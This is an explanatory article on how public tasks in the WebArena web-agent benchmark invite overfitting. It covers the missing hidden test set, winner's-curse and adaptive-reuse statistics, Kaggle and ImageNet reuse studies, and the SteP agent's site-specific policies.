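# Overfitting to Public Agent Benchmarks: WebArena and Its Missing Hidden Test Set

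## WebArena and its public tasks

WebArena is a benchmark for AI agents that operate websites, released in 2023 by a group centred on Carnegie Mellon University. It contains working copies of several kinds of site, including an online shop and a discussion forum. Agents carry out 812 tasks on these sites, such as looking up a customer's email address or posting a question. An agent's score, called its success rate, is the share of tasks that an automatic checker accepts as completed.

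An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act in a web browser. The model takes in text or images and outputs text. The rest of the agent, called the scaffold, converts the current web page into input for the model, carries out the action the model outputs (such as clicking a button or typing a phrase), returns the new page, and repeats until the model stops or the step limit is reached. The scaffold also includes prompts, memory, planning steps and hand-written rules. Many developers build on a model that another company trained, so they do most of their work on the scaffold.

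Machine-learning researchers usually split their examples into three sets. A system learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions while they build, for example by trying two prompts and keeping the one with the higher success rate. They use the test set only to score the finished system. A separate test set is needed because the winning version's validation score tends to be too high, since some of its advantage may be specific to the validation tasks. Overfitting occurs when gains on the tasks used for tuning do not carry over to new tasks of the kind the score should represent. An agent that completes 60% of its validation tasks and 50% of comparable test tasks has a validation-test gap of 10 percentage points. To keep developers from tuning on the test set, some organisers use a hidden test set, withholding its tasks, answers or both.

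### The sites, the templates and the checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose the kinds of site for *WebArena* by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They built one site of each kind from open-source software and filled it with data from real sites. The online shop has about 90,000 products. The forum, modelled on Reddit, has 95 subforums and 127,390 posts. The GitLab server, where programmers share code, has 300 repositories. The fourth site is the back office of an online store, where the owner manages orders and products. *WebArena* also includes a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of English Wikipedia and a few smaller tools.

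Developers run WebArena's sites on their own machines. Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the site's code and database, and restarting it resets the site to its starting state. This makes runs repeatable, unlike runs on live websites. But it also means that every developer works with the same products, customers and menus year after year, so site knowledge, the facts about how a particular website works that a developer gives to the agent, never goes out of date.

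WebArena's tasks come from templates, which are instructions with blanks. "Create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" becomes one task with Reddit and GitLab in the blanks and another with GitLab and the shop. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, a little over three tasks per template on average. In the first preprint of Zhou and colleagues, the shop, the store's back office and GitLab each account for between 22% and 23% of the tasks, the map and the forum for about 13% each, and tasks that span several sites for 5.9%.

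Tasks from the same template are similar, though how similar varies. Copying a single named repository on GitLab takes a few clicks, while copying every repository that belongs to Facebook, a task from the same template, means repeating those clicks many times. Zhou and colleagues examined 61 templates, and their GPT-4 agent completed every task on only four of them. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that writes reusable routines into its memory as it works. They point out that a routine from one solved task should make other tasks from its template easier. To see how much their result depended on this, they also ran the agent on a subset with one task per template. It scored 33.2% there, against 35.5% on the full benchmark, so most of its success did not depend on learning from another task in the same template.

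There are two main kinds of checker. For tasks that ask for information, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Some of these tasks require an exact match, such as "Samantha Jones" for the customer with the most cancellations. Others require the answer to contain certain strings, such as a name and an email address. Where wording can vary, as with travel times, a language model (GPT-4 in the original version) judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. For tasks that require reaching a page or changing something on a site, a short program inspects the result, for instance by querying the site's database. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop lists no phone number, so an agent asked for it should answer "N/A".

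### One task from instruction to verdict

One task that the WebArena paper prints in full is "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'". The agent starts logged in to the forum. At each step the scaffold gives the model the instruction, the page's address and, in the original experiments, an accessibility tree, which is a stripped-down list of the page's elements, each with a number. The model answers with one action, such as a click on element 1582. To complete the task, it has to pick a subforum, open the new-post form, write the question and submit it. Then it issues a stop action. The original experiments allowed at most 30 actions.

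The checker then finds the address of the latest post, opens that page and extracts the text. It counts the task as complete if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC", regardless of the steps the agent took.

The instruction never mentions the nyc subforum, but an agent that posts a sensible question in another subforum fails. A developer who has read the checker can add a line to the prompt saying where to post questions about New York. The line would raise the score but be of little use on other websites.

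### Why validation and test are the same tasks

Anyone can read that checker, which the paper prints alongside four others and their reference answers. The rest are in the project's code repository. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *webarena* page, has instructions for running a script that writes one configuration file "for each test example". Each of the 812 files contains the instruction, the template behind it and the reference answer or checking rule. The README describes no separate validation set or hidden test set, and developers run the checkers locally. Steel.dev's *WebArena* page (2026), an outside ranking of browser agents, quotes several tasks from the repository's master file, test.raw.json.

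Wang and colleagues' method can learn from training examples before the test begins, and it did so on another benchmark. On WebArena, they had to let the agent learn during the test itself because, they write, the benchmark "only has test examples".

WebArena could have had a private test set, as AssistantBench does. AssistantBench has 214 tasks, which are time-consuming research questions on the open web. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) gives the split as 33 for development and 181 for testing. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) used only the 33 development tasks because the test set is private.

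WebArena's public tasks are labeled a test set, but they serve as both a validation set and a test set. They are the obvious place for a developer to check whether a new prompt helps, and the published score comes from the same tasks. "Validation-set overfitting" on WebArena therefore means overfitting to the tasks that also produce the final score. It doesn't show up as the usual gap between validation and test scores, because WebArena supplies only one set of tasks. Developers can hold out some of the 812 tasks themselves, but the benchmark neither requires this nor has a way to verify it.

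### The leaderboard and WebArena-Lite

WebArena's leaderboard is a public spreadsheet. Developers run the benchmark themselves and email their results to the WebArena team, and several of the highest entries are labeled "self-reported". Since September 2024 the team has required each submission to include raw trajectories, which are step-by-step records of the pages and the agent's actions. Outsiders can use them to see how the agent reached its score in the submitted run, but not how many earlier runs there were or which failures the developers fixed between runs.

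A full run is also slow, which is one reason much later work uses a smaller set. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, which consists of 165 of the 812 tasks. It excludes tasks that span several sites, and 30 tasks were repaired by hand because the reference answer was wrong, the checker was too strict or a bug made the task impossible. According to its setup instructions, *Setup for VAB-WebArena-Lite*, a run takes around 40 minutes instead of more than six hours. Shorter runs are convenient for research, but they also make it easy to try many versions of an agent on the same tasks.

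WebArena-Lite has training data. Five of its authors wrote roughly 40 task patterns with scripts that solve them, and used these to generate 1,186 training examples. But it has no hidden tasks, and its modified tasks are in a public file like the originals. It also can't serve as a fresh test for an agent tuned on WebArena, because its tasks come from WebArena.

Scores on WebArena-Lite depend heavily on the set-up. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in their own scaffold with a limit of 15 or 25 actions. The automatic checker accepted 26% to 31% of the tasks, far below what the best agents reach on the full benchmark with other scaffolds and limits.

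### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The paper's best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. The first preprint reported 10.59%, before Zhou and colleagues corrected errors in the tasks and improved their prompts. One later prompt told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. Removing the instruction raised the score to 14.41%. The paper openly reports both results as an experiment on prompts, but it is still a small, early case of comparing two prompts on the benchmark's own tasks and using the higher score as the headline result.

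Five computer science graduate students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%. Half of their failures came from misread instructions, incomplete answers or unfinished work. These errors explain a good part of the shortfall, although *WebATLAS* (2025), which tests its agent on WebArena-Lite, cites the 78% as a sign that many WebArena tasks cannot be done.

Agents have since come close to that figure. OpenAI's Operator reached 58.1% in January 2025 and IBM's CUGA 61.7% a month later. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, present an agent from the Japanese company NEC that completes 75.7% of the full set. They compare it with earlier agents, including SteP, which relies on hand-written policies, and they note what kind of hints each agent receives in its prompts:

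| Agent | All 812 tasks | 179-task subset | Hints in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.5% | 40.8% | site-specific |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.1% | no figure | site-specific |
| CUGA | 61.7% | 64.3% | site-specific |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | 74.9% | site-specific |
| cotomi Act, basic version | 74.4% | 76.5% | answer format only |
| cotomi Act, full version | 75.7% | 80.4% | answer format only |

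The 179 tasks are those for which the WebArena team published recordings of human attempts. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict on cotomi Act for these tasks, because the checker had accepted some failures and rejected some successes. The claim that the agent outperforms people is based on the resulting score of 80.4%.

The margin over the human rate is only about four tasks out of 179. The two sets of tasks also seem to differ slightly. WebArena's resources page (2023) lists 179 recordings, with one task from each template or group of similar templates, but the human rate of 78.24% matches 133 successes out of 170 and no whole number out of 179. Every agent with scores on both the subset and the full benchmark does better on the subset, by two to seven points. The subset is probably a little easier, so a full-benchmark score is not directly comparable with the human rate.

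Some of the newest models have results on a successor, *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), instead of WebArena. It covers other kinds of work, such as design and analytics. The best agents use GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and complete 62.3% of its tasks. This score can't be compared directly with WebArena scores because the tasks are different.

Unlike the other agents in the table, Cotomi Act has no site-specific hints in its prompts, but its scaffold was still developed on WebArena tasks. To choose how the agent should represent web pages and its own history, Oyamada and colleagues compared 39 configurations on 82 tasks from WebArena-Verified, a re-checked edition of the benchmark, with three runs each. With a small open model, the plainest configuration completed 40.6% of the tasks. Adding short descriptions of what had changed on the page raised this to 53.3%, the largest gain from any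 single change.

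## How choosing between versions on the same tasks raises a score

Tuning an agent on WebArena's public tasks can push its score above its success rate on new tasks in two ways. The developer can build in knowledge that helps only on these tasks, such as a rule naming the subforum where a checker expects a post. The developer can also try several versions and publish the best score, which tends to select a version that did well on these tasks partly by luck. This second effect requires no knowledge of the sites and no intention to game the benchmark. Unlike with the first, fairly simple statistics give a rough idea of its size.

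### The best of several equal versions

Start with a single version of an agent. Let p be its true success rate, the share it would complete of the much larger pool of tasks that the score should represent. The public tasks are only a sample from that pool, so the score will usually land somewhat above or below p. The standard error is the typical size of this miss. For n independent tasks, each of which the agent either completes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

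standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent with a true success rate of 60%, the standard error of the score is 1.7 percentage points on WebArena's 812 tasks and 3.8 points on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks.

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, all with a true success rate of exactly 60%, runs each one once, and publishes the highest score. Some versions will score above 60% and some below. Scores on this many tasks roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.87 by the standard error gives an expected inflation of 3.2 points on WebArena's 812 tasks and 7.1 points on WebArena-Lite's 165. On average, the developer would publish about 63% on WebArena or 67% on WebArena-Lite.

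| Equal versions tried | Highest draw, in standard errors | Inflation on 812 tasks | Inflation on 165 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.3 points | 9.6 points |

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. It depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of versions. Trying 100 versions instead of 20 adds about one point on the full benchmark, while switching to the smaller WebArena-Lite more than doubles the inflation.

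Choosing between only two versions raises a score slightly. Zhou and colleagues compared two GPT-4 prompts that scored 2.7 points apart. At such low success rates, picking the higher-scoring of two equally good prompts would add only about 0.7 points on average, so most of the 2.7-point difference is probably real.

Leaderboards add another round of selection. If 20 teams with equally good agents each ran WebArena once, the top score would be inflated by the same 3.2 points, even though no team had chosen between versions.

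Part of the luck comes from the agent rather than the tasks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. In one of Miller's examples, the tasks range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves, and run-to-run randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Averaging four runs per task halves the total variance, but extra runs can't reduce the other third, which comes from the choice of tasks.

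Agent developers rarely go this far, since runs are expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that agent evaluations seldom include error bars. When they tried to reproduce published results with five runs each, many published scores were higher than the best of the five. This is consistent with developers tending to publish their luckier runs, but doesn't prove it, because Kapoor and colleagues also found bugs in evaluation code that inflated some scores.

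### Versions that resemble one another

The table treats the 20 versions as if their successes were unrelated. In practice, versions of an agent usually share a model and most of the scaffold, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the public tasks happen to suit one version, they probably suit the others too. Such shared luck moves all the scores together. It can make the published score too high or too low, but it has no influence on which version wins, so selection doesn't turn it into a bias. Only the luck that differs between versions does that. If r is the correlation between two versions' results across tasks, then

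inflation = highest draw × √(1 − r) × standard error

When the correlation r between versions is 0.75, the square root of 1 − r is one half, and the inflation from choosing the best of 20 versions falls to 1.6 points on 812 tasks and 3.6 on 165. Developers can estimate r by counting the tasks on which two versions get different results. If each version completes 60% of the tasks and r is 0.75, they differ on 12% of them, or about 97 of WebArena's 812. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on 48%.

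A correlation of 0.75 may be too high an estimate for agents whose results vary a lot from run to run. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, even two runs of the same agent correlate at only one third. A correlation of 0.75 requires that, on most tasks, the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

So far all versions have been equally good. If some really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much for systems that rewrite their own prompts and keep whatever scores better. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true success rates and e the standard deviation of the luck that differs between them. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is

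s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the true success rates of 20 versions have a standard deviation of 2 points and their results correlate at 0.75. On WebArena's 812 tasks, e, the standard deviation of the random error that versions don't share, is about 0.9 points. The winner scores 4.1 points above the average version, and 3.4 of those points are real. On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, e is 1.9 points, and only 2.7 points of a 5.2-point lead are real. Selection finds a better version in both cases, but selecting on WebArena-Lite gives the developer a somewhat weaker agent and a more inflated score.

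Hu and Tang tested their model with small Qwen language models that sorted questions and bank queries into categories or solved school maths problems. In each round, the language model received a few failures and wrote four new versions of its own instruction. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection tasks. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection.

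For changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection tasks, the model predicted that the measured gain would be too high by 9.0 points with 16 tasks, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1 points. The prediction was sometimes off by several points in individual settings, so the model is more accurate for averages than for single cases. After many rounds on the same selection tasks, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

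Tuning an already good system gave worse results. When a newer Qwen model started from a competent instruction and used 16 selection tasks, the measured gains on the two sorting problems were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Few of the changes at that stage were real improvements of any size, so luck mostly decided which version won. The same may be true of WebArena agents that already complete 70% or more of the tasks, although Hu and Tang ran no experiments on agents. They expect random variation between runs to make the winner's curse larger, other things being equal.

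The effect also appears with larger evaluation sets, though it is harder to isolate. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Their reference value weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so some of that difference is the best prompt's real advantage over the others.

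### Tasks that share a template

The standard error formula assumes independent tasks, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about 3.4 tasks each. An agent that can find past orders in the shop will probably complete several tasks from a template about past orders, and a prompt change that breaks one of them will probably break others. Luck on one template can therefore move the score by several tasks at once, so the 812 tasks provide less information than 812 independent tasks would.

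The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per template, and ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on two tasks from the same template. If ρ is 0, the tasks can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, all tasks from a template succeed or fail together, so WebArena effectively has 241 tasks.

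If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.2, and WebArena is equivalent to about 370 independent tasks. The standard error for an agent at 60% rises from 1.7 to 2.5 points. If the differences between versions are grouped to the same degree, the inflation from picking the best of 20 unrelated versions rises from 3.2 to 4.7 points. With the same grouping, the inflation is 2.4 points if the versions' results correlate at 0.75.

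The assumed value of 0.5 may well be too high. Zhou and colleagues' early agents often completed just one task from a template and failed the rest, so ρ is clearly below 1. Miller gives real figures for three other benchmarks whose questions come in groups. Accounting for the groups multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Under the design effect formula, these increases imply ρ values of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. RACE-H is the closest to WebArena in group size, with a little over three questions per passage. If WebArena's tasks were related as weakly as those questions, its standard error would rise by only about 11%.

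The correction is right when the score supports a claim about web tasks in general, most of which fit none of the 241 templates. It is too large for a claim about new tasks from the same templates, because the templates are then the full set rather than a sample from a larger one.

### Changes that depend on earlier scores

The calculations for 20 versions assume that the developer built all of them before seeing any scores. In practice, developers use each score to decide what to change next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can inflate a score much faster.

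Suppose a developer tests 20 small prompt changes one at a time, and each changes the result on about 16 of WebArena's 812 tasks (2%). On new tasks, each would fix as many as it breaks, so all 20 are worthless. On the public tasks, about half will look helpful by chance, each raising the score by an average of 0.4 points. Adopting only the best-looking change raises the score by about 0.9 points. Adopting all ten that looked helpful raises it by about 4 points if their effects add up, with no improvement on new tasks. Running the final agent again won't expose the problem, because the ten changes do fix more of these 812 tasks than they break.

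Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how much data an analyst needs to keep many such measurements accurate. They call each measurement, such as the share of tasks a version completes, a query. For k queries fixed in advance, the required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of k. When queries can depend on earlier answers and the analyst computes ordinary averages, the requirement can grow in proportion to k. For a fixed set of n tasks, the worst-case error therefore grows like √(log k / n) in the fixed case and √(k / n) in the adaptive case.

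The difference comes from the number of versions that the guarantee has to cover. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a standard result for the fixed case: the probability that any of k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). An adaptive developer may run only 20 versions, but which 20 depends on the scores. If each score leads to one of two next steps, there are about a million (2²⁰) versions that the developer could end up running. Since nobody knows beforehand which path the scores will select, a simple guarantee has to hold for all of them. For 812 independent tasks and 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

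| Scores seen | Largest error, versions fixed in advance | Largest error, each version depends on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 8.1 points | 66 points |

These are upper limits on the error, and typical errors are much smaller. But the adaptive column assumes that the developer learns only which of two next steps to take from each run. A WebArena developer sees the result of every task and a record of every action, and can use all of it.

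Adding random noise to each answer makes adaptive reuse safer. Dwork and colleagues show that it reduces the data needed to roughly the square root of the number of queries. According to *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023), no computationally efficient method can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But noise, like Blum and Hardt's limits on feedback, only works if an organiser keeps the test data and controls what developers learn from it. Neither method works on WebArena, because developers run the checkers themselves.

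### Large studies that found little overfitting

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues thought that competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, already showed clear evidence of overfitting. During a Kaggle contest, a public leaderboard shows each entry's score on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, and participants don't see their scores on it until the contest ends. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest about detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to climb the public leaderboard. The team ranked first on that leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking.

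Larger studies have found much less of a problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had tuned models on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of older and newer models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

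Recht and colleagues think accuracy dropped because the new images were somewhat harder, although the drop looks at first like massive overfitting. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test images, later models should have gained much less on the new ones. In fact, each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. To support their explanation, Recht and colleagues built two other new ImageNet sets from images that human annotators had agreed on more often. Average accuracy was only 3 points below the original on one and 2 points above it on the other.

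Recht and colleagues reproduced ImageNet's validation set because most papers had both developed and tested their models on it, which makes their result especially relevant to WebArena. A decade of tuning and reporting on the same public examples did not produce the pattern expected from overfitting. But their experiment can't rule out that test-set reuse inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount, which would leave both the ranking and the slopes intact.

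In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images by using Kaggle's own data. Kaggle usually splits its test data into public and private parts at random, so a systematic gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting. Across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, they found little evidence of it. Among contests scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, and its public and private scores still agreed closely. For the top 10% of submissions in the most popular contests, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point, and the public score wasn't always higher.

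These strong results count particularly against the worst case. The √(k / n) bound would have allowed an error of more than 20 points if the 35,247 submissions are treated as a single adaptive sequence. People who try to improve a model evidently don't behave like the adversary in the theory.

### Where agent benchmarks differ

The Kaggle results are less reassuring about the winner's curse on a small benchmark. The public test set in the busiest contest had 249,344 examples. At 60% accuracy, the score of the best of 35,247 unrelated, equally good submissions would be inflated by less than half a percentage point. The best-of-k formula therefore predicts what Roelofs and colleagues found. WebArena has about 300 times fewer examples, which makes the standard error 17 times larger. Agent developers try far fewer versions, because a full run takes hours, but going from 35,247 versions to 20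 cuts the inflation by only a bit more than half.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse. Of the 34 contests they examined that were scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of the five had a faulty split between the public and private test sets, and three had roughly 200 examples or fewer in at least one of those sets. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, which is a more extreme form of the template problem. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these contests as cases of overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. Still, these five contests, in which the public score predicted the private score poorly, are the ones most like an agent benchmark.

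How a developer uses the tasks can matter as much as how many there are. The cotomi Act team compared 39 configurations on 82 tasks. If the results of equally good configurations correlate at 0.75, picking the best of 39 would inflate the winner's score on those tasks by about 6 points. The largest gain the team reported, nearly 13 points, is about twice that, so it's unlikely to be luck alone. Because the 82 tasks are only a tenth of the benchmark, that inflation would add just 0.6 points to a score on all 812. If the team had compared the 39 configurations on the full benchmark, the published score would have been inflated by about 2 points.

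The biggest difference is what a developer can change. One explanation Recht and colleagues offer for the lack of overfitting is that image researchers had a limited choice of models. They trained every network in much the same way on the same training images, and the test labels they could see influenced the networks only indirectly, through choices such as the network's design. An agent's scaffold is text and code, so a developer can write what a particular task requires directly into it. Kaggle participants couldn't write in the test labels because they didn't have them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. The best-of-k formula doesn't limit this kind of inflation, because the developer no longer depends on getting a lucky version.

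## Hand-written policies for known tasks: the SteP agent

In mid-2024, the top agent on WebArena's leaderboard was SteP, whose developers had written instructions for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. It scored 35.8%, more than double the best agent in the WebArena paper and over 10 points ahead of the next entry. At that success rate, publishing the highest score from 20 equally good versions would add only about 3 points, so luck can't explain most of the lead.

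### A stack of policies

Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *SteP* that a web agent needs advice for many different situations, but that the model tends to overlook parts of this advice when it is all in one prompt. They therefore split the advice into policies. Each policy is a prompt for one kind of subtask, such as finding an order, and contains general instructions, the available actions, and advice and examples for that subtask. On WebArena, GPT-4 Turbo carries out every policy.

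The agent keeps its active policies in a stack, a pile in which only the top policy is in control. At each step, the model reads the top policy's prompt and the current page, then does one of three things:

- It acts on the page, for instance by clicking a link. The action and the resulting page go into that policy's history.
- It calls another policy, which goes on top of the stack with an empty history.
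- It ends the current policy, which comes off the stack. Any answer goes into the history of the policy below.

Any policy can call any other policy or a new copy of itself. For example, to find a user's commits (saved code changes) in all repositories, one search policy can go through the repositories and call a second to search inside each.

For WebArena, Sodhi and colleagues wrote a library of 14 policies. They grouped templates that call for the same kind of work and designed policies around the groups. The shop's order-search policy, for example, covers six templates and 30 tasks. Altogether the library covers at least 50 templates out of 170 by their count, which is lower than the 241 in the WebArena paper. The prompts contain a good deal of site knowledge:

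| Site | What the policies do | One of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | find commits, search issues, create a project, create a group | answer questions about an issue's status in the form "No, it is open" |
| Forum | find a subreddit, find a user | add "/user/" and the user's name to the forum's address |
| Store back office | find reviews, find an order, search for a customer | search for a product by the first word of its name only |
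| Shop | search orders, list products, search reviews | answer "N/A" if asked to change an order's delivery address |
| Map | find directions, find the nearest place | never type "CMU" into the search box |

Some of this knowledge would carry over to other sites better than the rest. The rule for finding users should work on any forum that runs the same software with the same settings. The rule about "CMU", short for Carnegie Mellon University, works around a quirk of WebArena's map search. The delivery-address rule nearly gives the agent the answer, because WebArena's checkers mark "N/A" as correct for impossible tasks. Other advice, such as noting each page visited to avoid reopening it, is useful almost anywhere.

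### One task through the stack

One of WebArena's forum tasks is to find a subreddit about Pittsburgh and post the question "places for new drivers to learn driving" there. With SteP's printed prompts, a successful run would go roughly as follows:

1. The stack holds only the base policy, which has the full instruction. The model calls `find_subreddit` with the query "Pittsburgh".
2. `find_subreddit` is now on top of the base policy. Its prompt has directions for this forum: open the Forums page, switch to the alphabetical list to see every subreddit, and pick the closest match.
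3. The page's address now contains "/f/pittsburgh", which the prompt gives as the sign of success. The model ends `find_subreddit`, and the base policy regains control on the right page.
4. The base policy has no special directions for posting. The model opens the form, types the question, submits it and stops.

The policy contains the route to the list of subreddits but not the name of the correct one, which the model still has to choose. SteP is therefore somewhere between a general web agent and a table of memorised answers.

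### How much the written instructions contribute

Sodhi and colleagues compared SteP with two simpler agents given the policies' instructions and examples in a single prompt, cut off at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent with the shorter prompt completed 20% of the tasks, and the one with the longer prompt completed 23%. SteP completed 33%, while the best earlier agent in the comparison reached 15%. On some templates the longer prompt did worse than the shorter one, which fits the idea that the model loses track of long instructions. SteP also used fewer tokens per successful run, averaging about 22,700 against 52,000 for the agent with the longer prompt.

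This is decent evidence that splitting up the instructions helps. Both kinds of agent had site knowledge, so site knowledge alone doesn't explain the 10-point gap between SteP and the longer prompt. Some of the gap may come from instructions that didn't fit under the 8,000-token limit.

The comparison is less informative about overfitting. Sodhi and colleagues didn't run the stack on WebArena without site-specific instructions, so their results don't separate the effect of the stack from that of the site knowledge. The increase from 15% to 23% doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions either, because the model may have changed too.

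The results for individual sites suggest that site knowledge mattered a lot. Sodhi and colleagues report the largest gains on the shop and the forum, where their policies cover a larger share of the templates. On the forum, the average success rate per template rose from 11% for the best earlier agent to 59%. In the store's back office, it rose only from 11% to 24%. A later run on all 812 tasks, documented on the agent's code page, ASAPP Research's *SteP* (2023), shows a similar contrast. SteP completed 59.4% of the forum tasks but only 12.5% of those that span several sites. None of the 14 policies is specific to multi-site tasks, though these tasks may also be harder.

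### What happens when a site changes

SteP is the main example in the section on overfitting in *AI Agents That Matter*. Kapoor and colleagues object that it "hardcodes policies to solve the specific tasks included in WebArena". They single out the policy for reaching a forum user's profile, which has the agent append "/user/" and the name to the forum's base address instead of searching for the user. The printed prompt includes the address of the developers' own copy of the forum.

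On WebArena this shortcut is fast and reliable because the sites never change. If a live site changed the structure of its profile URLs, the rule would send the agent to the wrong page. An agent that looked for a link to the profile would be more likely to find it. WebArena can't measure this difference, so a developer has no reason to prefer the more robust method.

Kapoor and colleagues add that small risks compound, since an agent might call policies dozens of times in one task. If each call fails with probability q, independently of the others, and the task needs all n calls to succeed, then

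chance of completing the task = (1 − q)ⁿ

| Policy calls in the task | Each call fails 1% of the time | Each call fails 2% of the time | Each call fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 3 | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 36 | 70% | 48% | 16% |

With 36 calls, a failure rate of 2% per call would make about half of all attempts fail. But WebArena tasks rarely need that many calls. SteP took about 10 actions per task on average, and one policy call usually involves several actions, so the second row is closer to a typical task. Compounding failures matter more for longer jobs, such as checking every repository on a server.

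It is also wrong to assume that failures would be independent after a site redesign. A changed address breaks every call to the profile policy, including in tasks that use it only once. If a redesign made the shop's order-search policy useless, up to 30 tasks could fail together, lowering the WebArena score by up to 3.7 points. The loss might be smaller, because the policies are instructions to a model rather than fixed code, and the model may find another way when an instruction fails.

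Kapoor and colleagues expect SteP's success rate to be "drastically lower" on completely new websites because none of its policies would work, but they didn't test this. A large drop seems likely, although "none" is probably too strong because some of the policies' advice is general. SteP can also click and type without calling a specialised policy, so its success rate needn't fall to zero. Earlier GPT-4 agents without SteP's library reached about 15% on WebArena, which is a rough guide to how SteP might do on new sites of similar difficulty. SteP's later result on WebChoreArena tests only part of the prediction, because that benchmark sets new tasks on WebArena's existing sites.

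### The lookup table

Kapoor and colleagues give a lookup table as an extreme example of overfitting. To score 100% on WebArena, the table would need 812 entries. Each entry would be the reference answer if the task is to find information, or a recorded series of actions if the task is to change a site. The recorded actions should work again because the site restarts in the same state. Such an agent wouldn't need a language model, and it would be useless for any task not in the table.

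"AI Agents That Matter" describes this kind of overfitting as much more serious than contamination, which occurs when benchmark tasks end up in a model's training data. A model exposed to the tasks in training may not remember them, and remembering a task's text doesn't necessarily help it find the right button. Knowledge written into the scaffold, however, is available on every run. Agent benchmarks are also small, typically a few hundred tasks, so one team can write such knowledge by hand.

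The argument is convincing about how far each problem can raise a score, but detection is a separate question. Outsiders can read a published prompt, while they usually can't inspect a model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues could criticise the profile rule in detail because Sodhi and colleagues had published it. Kapoor and colleagues also note that a literal lookup table would be obvious, but that subtler overfitting can be very hard to detect. SteP is one of the subtler cases, since each policy serves many tasks and the model still makes decisions within it.

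### Faults in the evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues also found three faults in how SteP's developers had run and scored the benchmark. These faults are separate from overfitting, since a hidden test set wouldn't prevent them and fixing them wouldn't remove any of the agent's knowledge of the sites.

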